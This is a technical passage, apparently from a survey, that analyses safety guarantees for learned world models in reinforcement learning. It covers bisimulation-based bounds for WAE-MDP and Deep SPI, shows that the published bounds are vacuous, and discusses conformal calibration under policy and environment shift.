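The lamp affects neither rewards nor labels, so the two kinds of delivery belong to one group. Both corridor junctions lead to that group with probability 90%, so they may share a code. The shortcut junction needs its own code because its collision probability is 30%.

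The definition is all-or-nothing. A collision probability of 10.001% at the shortcut would rule out a merger just as firmly as 30% does. Learned models are never exactly right, so they need a graded version, the *bisimulation distance*. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and properties that depend only on labels, the distance is 1 if the labels of $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ. Otherwise it is

$$d(s_1,s_2) = \gamma\, W_d\bigl(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s_1),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid s_2)\bigr),$$

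where $P_\pi$ gives the next-state probabilities under the policy and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance computed with $d$ itself. The definition is circular but harmless. One can start with a distance of zero everywhere and apply the rule repeatedly, and the discount factor makes the values settle.

In the example, changing the corridor's outcomes to match the shortcut's requires moving 20% of the probability from delivery to collision, which are a distance of 1 apart. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance between the corridor and shortcut junctions is therefore $0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.198$. The distance between the two corridor junctions is 0.

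A version for rewards adds $(1-\gamma)\,|r_\pi(s_1) - r_\pi(s_2)|$ to the right-hand side, where $r_\pi$ is the average reward under the policy. Discounted returns from two states then differ by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, where $d$ is this reward-based distance. Discounted failure probabilities, in which a failure $t$ steps ahead counts as $\gamma^t$, differ by at most the label-based $d$.

### Local losses and two bounds

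Nobody can compute this distance for an unknown environment with continuous states. Two simpler quantities can bound it. Let $\phi(s)$ be the code of state $s$, and let $\xi$ be the long-run distribution of states and actions when a policy runs in the real environment. The *local losses* are

$$L_r = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\xi}\,\bigl|r(s,a) - \widehat{r}(\phi(s),a)\bigr|,$$

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\xi}\,\mathrm{TV}\bigl(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \widehat{P}(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\bigr),$$

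where $\phi P$ is the true distribution of the next state's code. The general definition uses the Wasserstein distance. With a finite set of codes, any two different codes count as 1 apart, and the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, use two bounds. One limits the average distance between a state and its own code:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\xi}\, d(s,\phi(s)) \le \frac{L_r + \gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

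For failure probabilities the argument is short. Let $G$ be the average gap between the real discounted failure probability and the one in the latent model. At any state, the gap is at most $\gamma$ times the sum of the transition error there and the average gap at the next state. Because $\xi$ is the long-run distribution, the next state has the same distribution as the present one, so its average gap is again $G$. Hence $G \le \gamma L_P + \gamma G$, which gives

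$$G \le \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The other bound concerns two states that share a code:

$$d(s_1,s_2) \le \frac{L_r + \gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)} + \frac{1}{\xi(s_2)}\right).$$

The bound follows from the limit on the average distance. If a state makes up a share $\xi(s)$ of all steps, its distance is at most $1/\xi(s)$ times the average. For two states that each account for 1% of steps, the last factor in the bound is 200. In a continuous environment, a single state usually has probability zero, so the bound is infinite.

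The same reasoning applies to regions. If the shortcut accounts for 1% of steps, the average distance there can be 100 times the overall average. The local loss can therefore be low even when the shortcut is badly modelled, just as coverage could be 90% overall but 25% there. The losses are also measured under one policy, so *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) restricts how far each update may move the policy.

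### From DeepMDP to finite models

Gelada and colleagues introduced these losses to justify a way of training encoders. Their model, DeepMDP, learns to predict rewards and the next latent state. They prove that if both losses are small, the model's values are close to the real ones. They distinguish local losses from *global* losses, which take the largest error over all states and actions. Global losses support stronger theorems, but measuring them requires data from every state and action. An agent never sees many of the states in a hard exploration game such as Montezuma's Revenge.

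DeepMDP's theory did not yet give a usable certificate. Gelada and colleagues connected their losses to bisimulation only in the global case, and speculated that a local version should exist. To prove their theorems, they also assumed that the latent transitions don't drive nearby states apart too quickly, which they called a relatively strong assumption. Their experiments treated the environment and the model as deterministic, which reduces the Wasserstein distance to the distance between two points. Adding the two losses to an ordinary agent's training greatly improved its play on Atari games.

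In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) proved bisimulation bounds for local losses and allowed random transitions. Their VAE-MDP has a finite set of codes, so transition error can be measured by total variation, which never exceeds 1. This makes the assumption about diverging states unnecessary. But total variation counts a prediction that lands in the neighbouring code as a complete miss.

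VAE-MDP was difficult to train. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a substitute for the transition loss, so progress in training does not guarantee a better bound. It also suffers from *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder stops distinguishing its inputs. In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, one version ended up with only two codes.

A collapsed model can even have a very low transition loss, because predicting the next code is easy when there are hardly any codes. But a policy that receives only those codes can barely adapt its actions to the situation. Delgrange and colleagues therefore select models by the policy's performance as well as by the losses.

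### How WAE-MDP works

Their 2023 model, WAE-MDP, puts the local losses directly into the training objective. It starts from a policy already trained with an ordinary deep reinforcement learning method.

The encoder turns each state into a string of 9 to 14 bits, which allows between 512 and 16,384 codes. Some of the bits copy the state's labels, which in CartPole record whether the cart's position or the pole's angle is unsafe. A state labelled unsafe therefore never shares a code with one labelled safe, but the code may omit information that predicts a later failure.

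The transition model predicts the bits one after another, each conditioned on the earlier ones. Delgrange and colleagues show why this matters with a small example, in which a state leads to a goal half the time and to an unsafe state the other half. A model that predicted the "goal" and "unsafe" bits independently would assign 25% probability to both being true and 25% to neither, although both combinations are impossible.

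Training minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} + L_r + \beta\,(D + L_P).$$

The reconstruction error measures how well a decoder recovers the original states and actions from the codes. $D$ is a Wasserstein distance between two long-run distributions of latent transitions. The first comes from running the original policy in the environment, encoding its states and actions, and using the latent model to predict the next code. The second comes from running a new policy entirely inside the latent model. The weight $\beta$ balances reconstruction against the two regularising terms.

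The method computes each Wasserstein term as the largest difference in average output that any function of slope at most 1 can produce between the two distributions. It trains additional networks to approximate the function that gives this maximum. If the approximation is poor, the distance is underestimated, so the training loss is not itself a certificate.

The new policy is a *distilled* copy of the original. It chooses actions from codes alone, so it can run in both the environment and the latent model. The original policy needs the full state and cannot run in the latent model by itself. The guarantee therefore covers only the distilled policy, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy that policy.

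The distilled policies usually performed as well as the originals and sometimes better. Training took as little as a tenth of the time VAE-MDP needed. Delgrange and colleagues found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

The last step is verification. Delgrange and colleagues compute the discounted failure probability on the latent model with *value iteration*. Each failed code gets the value 1, and each code where the run has ended safely gets 0. Every other code gets

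$$\widehat{V}(c) = \gamma \sum_{c'} \widehat{P}_{\pi}(c' \mid c)\,\widehat{V}(c'),$$

where $\widehat{P}_\pi$ is the latent transition probability under the distilled policy. Repeating the update makes the values converge. The result is exact for the latent model, up to numerical precision, and the local losses are supposed to bound its distance from the truth.

### Estimating the losses from experience

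The reward loss is easy to estimate. The distilled policy runs in the environment for $T$ steps, and one averages the differences between real and predicted rewards. The transition loss is harder because it compares whole distributions, while each step reveals only one next state. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on it:

$$\widehat{L}_P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Bigl[1 - \widehat{P}\bigl(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), a_t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

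This is one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, averaged over all steps. It penalises a model for honest uncertainty. Suppose a forklift really blocks a junction 10% of the time and the model predicts exactly that. Its true transition loss is 0, but on average the estimate is

$$1 - (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.18.$$

If every step had this much randomness, the bound on the error in the failure probability at $\gamma = 0.99$ would be 17.8, even though the model is perfect.

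Coarse codes can produce the same figure without any randomness in the environment. Suppose the robot always takes ten steps to cross the area that one code covers. The code doesn't record how far the robot has got, so the model's best prediction at each step is a 90% chance of staying and a 10% chance of leaving. The average error is again 0.18, but this time it is the true loss, so a better estimator would not reduce it.

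The estimate comes with a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, which says that with high probability it is within a small margin of the quantity it estimates. For a margin $\varepsilon$ and a failure chance $\delta$, the number of steps required is

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the VAE-MDP experiments, Delgrange and colleagues chose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$, which require about 33,400 steps. The formula is based on Hoeffding's inequality, whose standard form assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of one run are correlated, so the count is reliable only if the samples are close to independent.

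The bound on the failure probability multiplies the margin by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a margin of 0.01 alone adds 0.99 to a bound on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Reducing that contribution to 0.01 would take about 330 million steps by the same formula. Sharper inequalities need far fewer steps when the losses are close to zero, but the junction example suggests that the estimated transition loss will seldom be that small.

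### The bound on five published models

Delgrange and colleagues report results for five standard control tasks at $\gamma = 0.99$. The two bounds in the table below follow from their estimated losses. The failure probabilities are discounted values from the latent model. The last column gives the difference between the average return measured in the environment and the return computed in the latent model, both from the start of a run.

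| Task | Transition loss | Bound on average distance | Bound on error in failure probability | Computed failure probability | Measured gap in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.400 | 40.1 | 39.6 | 0.032 | 3.71 |
| MountainCar | 0.382 | 39.3 | 37.8 | 0 | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 0.649 | 67.8 | 64.3 | 0.002 | 2.22 |
| LunarLander | 0.131 | 15.1 | 13.0 | 0.070 | 0.037 |
| Pendulum | 0.540 | 56.1 | 53.4 | 0.035 | 4.33 |

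Every bound in the table is vacuous, because neither a bisimulation distance nor an error in a probability can exceed 1. The theory assumes rewards between −½ and ½, so two rewards differ by at most 1, and the factor $1-\gamma$ in the definition then keeps the bisimulation distance at or below $(1-\gamma) + \gamma = 1$. The smallest bound, for LunarLander's failure probability, is 13 times the largest possible error. The model gives LunarLander a failure probability of 7%, but under the theorem the true value could be anything from 0 to 100%.

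Discounted returns have a different scale. With these rewards they can differ by up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so a bound of 40 might look informative for them. But 40 limits the distance, and turning it into a limit on returns multiplies it by another 100. Delgrange and colleagues also prove a direct bound on the average gap in return,

$$\frac{L_r + \gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ limits how much the latent model's value can differ between two codes. For CartPole, this falls below the trivial limit of 100 only if $K$ is less than about 2.5. The table of results does not give $K$.

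For LunarLander, the reward loss alone contributes 2.07 to this bound, about 56 times the measured gap of 0.037. The comparison isn't a strict test, because the bound averages over all states the policy visits, while the gap was measured only at the start. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the measured gap. Still, the comparison suggests that the model predicts this policy's return far more accurately than the theorem guarantees.

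The VAE-MDP paper reports transition losses between 0.2 and 0.6 for most models and describes these values as upper bounds on the average bisimulation distance. But its own theorem multiplies the loss by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the theorem's bound is larger than the reported loss for any discount factor above one half.

Discounting also makes the computed failure probabilities hard to interpret. In every task except CartPole, the specification registers a failure only when the episode ends. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 200 has a weight of 0.13, and one at step 500 has a weight of less than 0.01. Acrobot's value of 0.002 could therefore mean that failures are rare or that they come late.

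A vacuous bound might still help rank models, as the robot's ensemble spread helped rank predictions. LunarLander has the lowest transition loss and the smallest gap in return, but Acrobot has the highest loss and the second-smallest gap. Five models are too few to show whether the bound ranks models correctly, and their tasks and rewards differ.

### How small the loss would have to be

The next table shows the bound on the failure probability's error for several transition losses and discount factors.

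| Transition loss | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (CartPole) | 3.6 | 39.6 | 400 |
| 0.131 (LunarLander) | 1.2 | 13.0 | 131 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a guarantee to within five percentage points requires a transition loss of about 0.0005. LunarLander's loss is 260 times that, and CartPole's is nearly 800 times. Using more codes could reduce the loss caused by coarse codes, but each extra bit doubles the number the verifier has to handle. Delgrange and colleagues had already reduced LunarLander to 14 bits to make verification practical. These tasks have at most eight state variables, far fewer than a camera image has pixels.

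A smaller discount factor gives a smaller bound, but it also gives less weight to later failures. CartPole's bound falls below 1 only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.71, and LunarLander's only when it is below about 0.88. At 0.71, a failure ten steps ahead counts only 3% as much as an immediate one, so the guarantee would be almost no help in judging whether the pole stays up for a whole episode.

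An engineer who cares about one whole episode can avoid discounting. By the simulation lemma, the error in the failure probability from the start is at most the sum of the average transition errors at each step, which is about $200\,L_P$ for episodes of 200 steps. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 then requires a loss of 0.00025 or less, whereas LunarLander's loss would give a bound of 26.

### Can a better proof help?

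Part of the excess comes from counting the same probability more than once, as Lobel and Parr showed for the simulation lemma. They expect their argument to improve other results too. It adapts easily to a single failure event. If the transition error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, one can pair real and predicted runs so that they separate with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A separation at step $t$ changes the discounted failure probability by at most $\gamma^t$. Adding up the possibilities gives

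$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This bound can never exceed 1. With CartPole's loss as $\varepsilon$ it is 0.98, and with LunarLander's it is 0.93. These bounds are no longer vacuous, but they are too close to 1 to be of much use. They also require a limit on the error that holds at every state, while the published losses are averages. A five-point guarantee still requires an error of about 0.0005.

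A much better bound therefore has to weight each error by its effect on value, as the exact identity behind the simulation lemma does. A finite latent model makes this easier, because value iteration has already computed $\widehat{V}$ for every code. Confusing two codes with nearly the same failure probability should add almost nothing to the bound, but the transition loss counts the error in full, as total variation did in the ceiling-lamp example.

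Estimating the losses for the existing bounds requires running the distilled policy in the real environment. An engineer could also count failures during the same runs and bound the failure rate directly, without a world model. With episodes of 200 steps, the 33,400 steps make 167 episodes. If none of them failed and the episodes were independent, the failure rate would be below about 3% at the same 99.5% confidence. This is far stronger than any bound in the table.

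Delgrange and colleagues see the latent model's advantage as letting a user check properties that nobody had in mind when collecting the data, whereas counting failures answers one question chosen beforehand. The model can also estimate the probability of failure from situations that are too dangerous to try repeatedly. But these may be the situations that the policy seldom visits, where the average loss is least informative about the error.

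## Does the guarantee survive when the agent changes its behaviour?

Engineers train world models to find better policies. But local losses and conformal coverage describe the model only under the policy that collected the data, and a better policy visits other states and picks other actions. Statisticians call a change in the distribution of inputs *covariate shift*. Here the agent causes the shift by moving towards states and actions for which the model predicts good outcomes, including those for which it does so wrongly.

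One remedy is to keep the new policy close enough to the old one that the old measurements still bound its error. The other is to let the policy change and correct the measurements.

### How an update can make things worse

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange et al.) gives two small examples of the problem. In one, an agent almost always follows a route that ends in a steady reward of 1 per step. Very occasionally it takes a different action that leads to a region where every reward is negative. That region supplies so little training data that the model can be badly wrong about it while both local losses stay close to zero. In this example, the model predicts a reward of 20 for one of the region's latent states. The best policy under the model therefore goes straight to that region, much as the delivery agent would take the shortcut.

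The other failure comes from the encoder, and it can happen even if the agent has visited every state. Suppose the environment sends the agent to state A with probability 90% and to state B with probability 10%, and the encoder gives both states the same code. This does no harm while the agent takes its usual action, because A and B are then worth the same. Exploration then reveals that a different action sometimes earns +2. It does so in A, but in B it costs 20. If the agent switches to this action wherever it sees the shared code, it earns on average

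$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2.$$

The agent should take the new action in A only, but a policy that takes the shared code as input cannot distinguish the two states. Data from the old policy gave the encoder almost no training signal to separate them.

### Limiting the change

Earlier methods for safe policy improvement avoid such surprises by bounding the model's error at every state and action. This takes enough samples of every combination, which is impossible with camera images. Delgrange and colleagues limit the policy instead. Let $\pi_0$ be the present policy, $\pi_1$ the proposed one, and

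$$\kappa = \max_{s,a} \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

the largest factor by which any action's probability rises. They allow only updates that keep this ratio between $2-C$ and $C$ for every state and action, where $C$ is a constant slightly above 1. The new policy must also use exactly the same actions in each state as the old one, so it can neither introduce an action nor drop one.

The limit lets them reuse the argument for local losses from the previous section. Let $G$ be the average gap between the real value of $\pi_1$ and its value in the model, taken over the states that $\pi_0$ visits. In each of those states, $\pi_1$ picks any given action at most $\kappa$ times as often as $\pi_0$ does. The average one-step error under $\pi_1$ is therefore at most $\kappa$ times the error measured under $\pi_0$, and the same factor applies to the gap that remains at the next state:

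$$G \le \kappa\,(L_r + \gamma K L_P) + \gamma\kappa\, G.$$

$L_r$ and $L_P$ are the local losses under the old policy, and $K$ limits how much the model's value can change per unit of distance between latent states. If $\gamma\kappa$ is below 1, one can solve for $G$:

$$G \le \frac{L_r + \gamma K L_P}{1/\kappa - \gamma}.$$

This is an average over many states, while an engineer usually wants the value from the start of a run. If episodes last $N$ steps on average, each run passes through the start once in $N$ steps, so the gap there can be about $N$ times the average. Theorem 2 of the paper states

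$$|J(\pi_1) - \widehat{J}(\pi_1)| \le N\,\frac{L_r/\gamma + K L_P}{1/\kappa - \gamma}.$$

Everything on the right-hand side except $K$ and $\kappa$ comes from running the old policy. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues in the first section lacked this property, because its error term for a proposed policy is an average over the states that the proposed policy will visit.

Theorem 3 applies the bound to both policies and subtracts:

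$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_0) \ge \widehat{J}(\pi_1) - \widehat{J}(\pi_0) - \zeta,$$

$$\zeta = N\left(\frac{L_r}{\gamma} + K L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/\kappa - \gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

An update is safe if the model predicts an improvement greater than $\zeta$. The theorem assumes that every episode eventually ends and that the encoder stays fixed during the update. Another theorem addresses the shared-code problem by showing that, for every policy within the limit, when losses are small, two states with very different values are likely to get distinct codes.

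### How much change the limit allows

The condition $\kappa < 1/\gamma$ is very strict. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 1.0101, so no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% of its current value. An agent that takes the shortcut on 10% of its runs could raise that only to 10.1%. The bound also weakens as $\kappa$ approaches the limit, because the factor $1/(1/\kappa-\gamma)$ grows.

| Largest rise in an action's probability | Example: from 10% to | Factor multiplying the losses |
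|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 10.05% | 199 |
| 0.9% | 10.09% | 926 |
| 1.0% | 10.1% | 10,100 |
| 1.1% | 10.11% | no bound |

The agent would have to make a large change through many small updates. Raising an action's probability from 10% to 90% takes about 320 updates of the largest allowed size, and the agent has to collect new data after each one because the losses must be measured under its current policy.

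The most widely used algorithm of this kind, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), takes larger steps. It stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by a chosen fraction, usually 10% or 20%. At 20%, 17 updates are enough to raise an action's probability from 10% to 90%. But Theorems 2 and 3 would cover a rise of 20% only if $\gamma$ were below 0.83, where a reward ten steps away keeps at most 16% of its weight. For a rise of 10%, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.91.

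The limit is this tight because small changes multiply over time. If $\pi_1$ raises each action's probability by a factor $\kappa$, it can make a particular sequence of $t$ actions $\kappa^t$ times as likely. Discounting scales the importance of what happens at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the combined factor is $(\gamma\kappa)^t$. The sum of these factors over all $t$ is finite only if $\gamma\kappa$ is below 1.

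For a task with a fixed number of steps, the sum has finitely many terms, so an engineer doesn't need the condition and can add the factors $\kappa, \kappa^2, \kappa^3$ and so on directly. If the average one-step error under the old policy is the same at every step, the bound grows as follows.

| Largest rise in an action's probability | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times | 1.7 times |
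| 10% | 1.8 times | 1,500 times |
| 20% | 3.1 times | 5 million times |

So PPO's usual steps are compatible with a guarantee for a ten-step delivery, though with a bound two or three times as large, but not for a hundred-step one. These figures assume the worst case, in which the new policy raises the probability of every action that leads to the model's errors. Such a policy is unlikely to arise by accident, but an optimiser will move towards it if those errors make a region look more rewarding than it is.

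Small updates do not make $\zeta$ small either. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, episodes last 200 steps, rewards lie between −½ and ½ and the model predicts them exactly, $K$ is 1, and no action's probability rises by more than 0.5%. With a transition loss of 0.001,

$$\zeta = 200 \times 0.001 \times (199 + 100) \approx 60,$$

while no two discounted returns can differ by more than 100. LunarLander's transition loss, the lowest in the previous section, was 131 times as large. Setting $K$ to 1 is also generous. Even if the model's rewards and transitions both have Lipschitz constant 1, the paper's formula gives $K = 1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

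The appendix contains a version of Theorem 3 that estimates the losses from experience. With the same figures, estimating $\zeta$ to within 1 point at 95% confidence would take about 53 billion steps.

### A maze and 57 Atari games

Delgrange and colleagues apply this theory in DeepSPI, a modified version of PPO. DeepSPI subtracts the model's prediction errors from the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. PPO's clipping then restrains updates to the encoder as well as the policy. If the model's losses were simply added to PPO's objective, training the encoder to predict better could shift the action probabilities beyond the limit even if the policy network did not change, because the policy takes the encoder's output as input.

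Clipping is weaker than the theorems' condition. It removes the incentive for the policy to change beyond the limit but doesn't prevent it from doing so, and according to the paper, enforcing the limit strictly is much harder. DeepSPI also updates the encoder and the policy together, whereas Theorem 3 holds the encoder fixed.

The test of the shared-code problem uses a maze that the agent sees as raw pixels. A junction sends the agent into an upper corridor 80% of the time and a lower one 20% of the time. Each of the five moves to the right earns 1 point. In the last cell of the upper corridor, moving up instead earns about 5.3 points, but in the last cell of the lower one it loses about 47. The table gives the discounted return of three policies.

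| Policy in the last cell | Return |
|---|---|
| Right in both corridors | 4.8 |
| Up in both corridors | −1.1 |
| Up in the upper corridor, right in the lower | 8.0 |

PPO's encoder merged the two final cells, and its policy converged to moving right, with a median return of about 4.8 over ten runs. DeepSPI kept the cells separate and reached a median return of about 8, also over ten runs, matching the best policy in the table.

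In the maze experiment, DeepSPI's clipping was set to $1/\gamma - 1$, as the theory suggests, according to the appendix. The published returns match $\gamma = 0.99, which makes the limit about 1%. PPO ran with its default settings. The two algorithms therefore differed both in their losses and in how much each update could change the policy, and it is unclear from this result how much each difference contributed.

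The Atari experiments covered 57 games, made less predictable by repeating the agent's previous action 30% of the time. DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO and PPO with DeepMDP's losses added. Its transition loss was on average 0.14 lower than DeepMDP's (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), while the reward losses did not differ significantly. A DeepSPI run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO.

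The experiments on these games used the default settings of CleanRL, a public collection of reinforcement learning programs, except for how they collected data. The paper does not give the clipping value. If it was in PPO's usual range and $\gamma$ was 0.99, Theorems 2 and 3 do not cover an update that changed the policy as much as clipping allows. In that case, the scores are good evidence that the training method works, but they were achieved without the guarantee.

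DeepSPI also improves its policy using real experience, while training the world model alongside it. Theorem 3 matters most when the agent learns from the model's predictions, as in a variant called DreamSPI. DreamSPI made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of PPO and DeepMDP. Delgrange and colleagues attribute this to PPO's reliance on fresh data from the current policy, which has too little variety for a model to learn from. Keeping the policy close to its data makes the guarantee possible but also limits what the model can learn.

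### Reweighting the calibration data

The alternative lets the policy change and corrects the calibration instead. This is possible because a new policy changes which situations the model has to predict, but not what happens in them. If a robot turns left at a certain speed on a certain floor, the result does not depend on why it turned left. An error recorded under the old policy is therefore still a valid example of an error in that situation, but the situation appears in the calibration data at a different rate than it would under the new policy.

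For example, suppose a robot makes 90% of its movements slowly and 10% fast. A margin of 12 centimetres covers 95% of the slow movements and 45% of the fast ones, which gives

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%.$$

When a new policy moves fast half the time, coverage falls to 70%, even though the model is as accurate as before at each speed. To correct the margin, an engineer can weight each slow case by $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each fast case by $0.5/0.1 = 5$, then choose the margin that covers 90% of the total weight.

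In general, the weight of a case is the ratio of its frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the old one. For a state $s$ and action $a$, Mittal and Gupta split it into two factors:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_1(s)}{d_0(s)} \times \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)},$$

where $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the distributions of states under the two policies. The action factor is easy to compute if both policies are known. The state factor is harder, because it depends on where the new policy will lead. It equals 1 only for the first decision after the switch, when the new policy starts from the states the old one left behind.

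The coverage guarantee needs only a small change to the rank argument of conformal prediction. Suppose someone shuffles the $n$ calibration cases together with the new case and asks which one is new. Under exchangeability, all $n+1$ are equally likely. If the new case comes from the new policy, case $i$ is the new one with probability

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{w(x_1) + \dots + w(x_{n+1})},$$

because the calibration cases all follow the old distribution and only the new case carries the extra factor $w$. The margin $q$ is therefore the smallest value for which

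$$\sum_{i\,:\,R_i \le q} w(x_i) \ge (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w(x_i),$$

where $R_i$ is the error of calibration case $i$. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule. If no finite margin satisfies the inequality, $q$ is infinite.

As in the earlier shortcut example, the margin is infinite for a route the robot has rarely taken. Suppose 2 of 1,000 recorded trips used the shortcut, and the new policy uses it on half of its trips. Each recorded shortcut trip then has weight 250, and the calibration weights add up to 1,000. When the robot is about to enter the shortcut, the new case adds another 250, which is 20% of the new total of 1,250. No finite margin can then cover 90%, so the route remains uncertified. If the old policy never used the shortcut, computing the weight would require dividing by zero, so the method does not apply. Deep SPI has the same limitation because it forbids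 actions that the old policy never took.

### What wrong weights cost

In practice the engineer has only estimated weights, $\widehat{w}$. These are the exact weights for some other distribution, $\widehat{Q}$, obtained by reweighting the old data with $\widehat{w}$. The method has its full coverage under $\widehat{Q}$. Moving from $\widehat{Q}$ to the true distribution $Q$ of the new policy's cases can change the probability of any event, including a miss, by at most the total variation between them. Mittal and Gupta therefore obtain

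$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \mathrm{TV}(Q,\widehat{Q}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \mathbb{E}\,|w - \widehat{w}|,$$

where the average runs over the old policy's data. If the estimated weights describe a distribution that is 5% away from the true one, a nominal 90% guarantees at least 85%.

An engineer can get the weights by training a classifier to tell whether a state and action came from the old policy or the new one. If the training data contains equal numbers of both and the classifier gives "new" a probability of $h$, the weight is $h/(1-h)$. The training needs only states and actions, not their outcomes, so the calibration can be ready before anyone knows how well the model predicts under the new policy. But getting states and actions from later in a run requires running the new policy or simulating it. Running it may carry the risk that the calibration was supposed to assess, and simulating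 it relies on the model being tested.

Mittal and Gupta also bound the weight error by the classifier's *regret*, the amount by which its log-loss exceeds the best possible. An engineer can estimate the regret, but the resulting guarantee is much looser.

### Reweighting on a robot arm

Mittal and Gupta tested four shifts on the robot arm, and the strongest caused the drop in coverage from 90% to 55% described in the first section. They repeated each test 50 times at a nominal coverage of 90%. The 192 transitions came from 15 recorded episodes in which the arm folded, picked up and pushed objects. The model's error rose with the size of the movement (rank correlation 0.82).

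| Total variation between calibration and test | Ordinary coverage | Coverage with learned weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, the weights brought coverage back from 55.0% to 90.9%. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally stable estimate. It fell from 500 to 73 because a few large movements received most of the weight. The margin grew only from 1.18 to 1.28, compared with a largest recorded error of 1.46.

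Under the strongest shift, capping every weight at 5 to keep a few cases from dominating raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%. The capped weights describe a milder shift than the real one, and the total variation distance from the true distribution rose from 0.9% to 18.7%.

Under the strongest shift, the total-variation bound guaranteed 89.1% coverage for the uncapped weights, while the bound based on the classifier's regret guaranteed 66.5%. An engineer working with a real robot could not compute the tighter total-variation bound, because it requires knowing the true distribution.

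The experiment is strong evidence that old calibration can fail badly and that the correction works when its assumptions hold. It was designed to satisfy those assumptions, since the shift depended only on the size of the movement, and the classifier received that number and had exactly the right mathematical form. In each repetition, the 500 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases were drawn from the same 192 transitions, so many test cases had already appeared in calibration. No planner chose the actions, and all the shifted cases came from the recorded data. With whole camera images as input, a classifier may separate two policies' data almost perfectly. Most of the old data would then get weights near zero, and the margins would become very wide or infinite.

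The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. To calibrate whole rollouts, as in the conformal section, the engineer would have to multiply the action ratios of all the steps. If a new policy doubles the probability of each of ten actions, the sequence gets a weight of 1,024. Even the mildest shift in the table keeps only 73% of the effective sample size per step. If ten such steps were independent, 500 runs would have an effective sample size of about 22.

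Deep SPI allows a ratio of 1.01, while the ratios in this experiment reached 20. Most of the difference comes from prediction length. Deep SPI has to bound all the effects of a changed policy, while the weights correct a single step whose distribution the engineer already knows. Over long runs, the ratios multiply in both methods. The weights are also calculated for one policy chosen in advance, so they do not account for a planner that picks the best-looking of many plans.

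### When the environment changes

Reweighting fails if the same action starts to have different results. For example, a wet floor lengthens the robot's stopping distance at every speed. Estimating the increase requires new observations, because reweighting dry-floor data can't show it.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the margin after every outcome. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the predicted set missed the outcome at step $t$ and 0 if it did not. The method starts with a target miss rate $\alpha$ and updates the rate it uses in practice:

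$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t).$$

After a miss, $\alpha_t$ falls and the next set is larger. After a success, $\alpha_t$ rises a little and the next set is smaller. If $\alpha_t$ drops below 0, the method predicts every possible outcome, and if it exceeds 1, it predicts none. This keeps $\alpha_t$ between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \eta}{\eta T}.$$

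The proof requires no assumptions about the environment, which may change at any time and in any way. With a target of 10% and $\eta = 0.01$, the share of misses lies between about 1% and 19% over 1,000 steps, and between about 9% and 11% over 10,000 steps.

This guarantee only covers the average over past predictions, though, and a safety proof needs a guarantee about the next step. With the same settings, a robot could satisfy it with 900 good predictions in the corridor followed by 100 misses in a row in the shortcut. A useless forecaster could also satisfy it by allowing every outcome nine times out of ten and no outcome the tenth time. The method also learns from its misses, which is acceptable for a weather forecast but less so where a single miss may be a collision.

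### Error bounds beyond the training data

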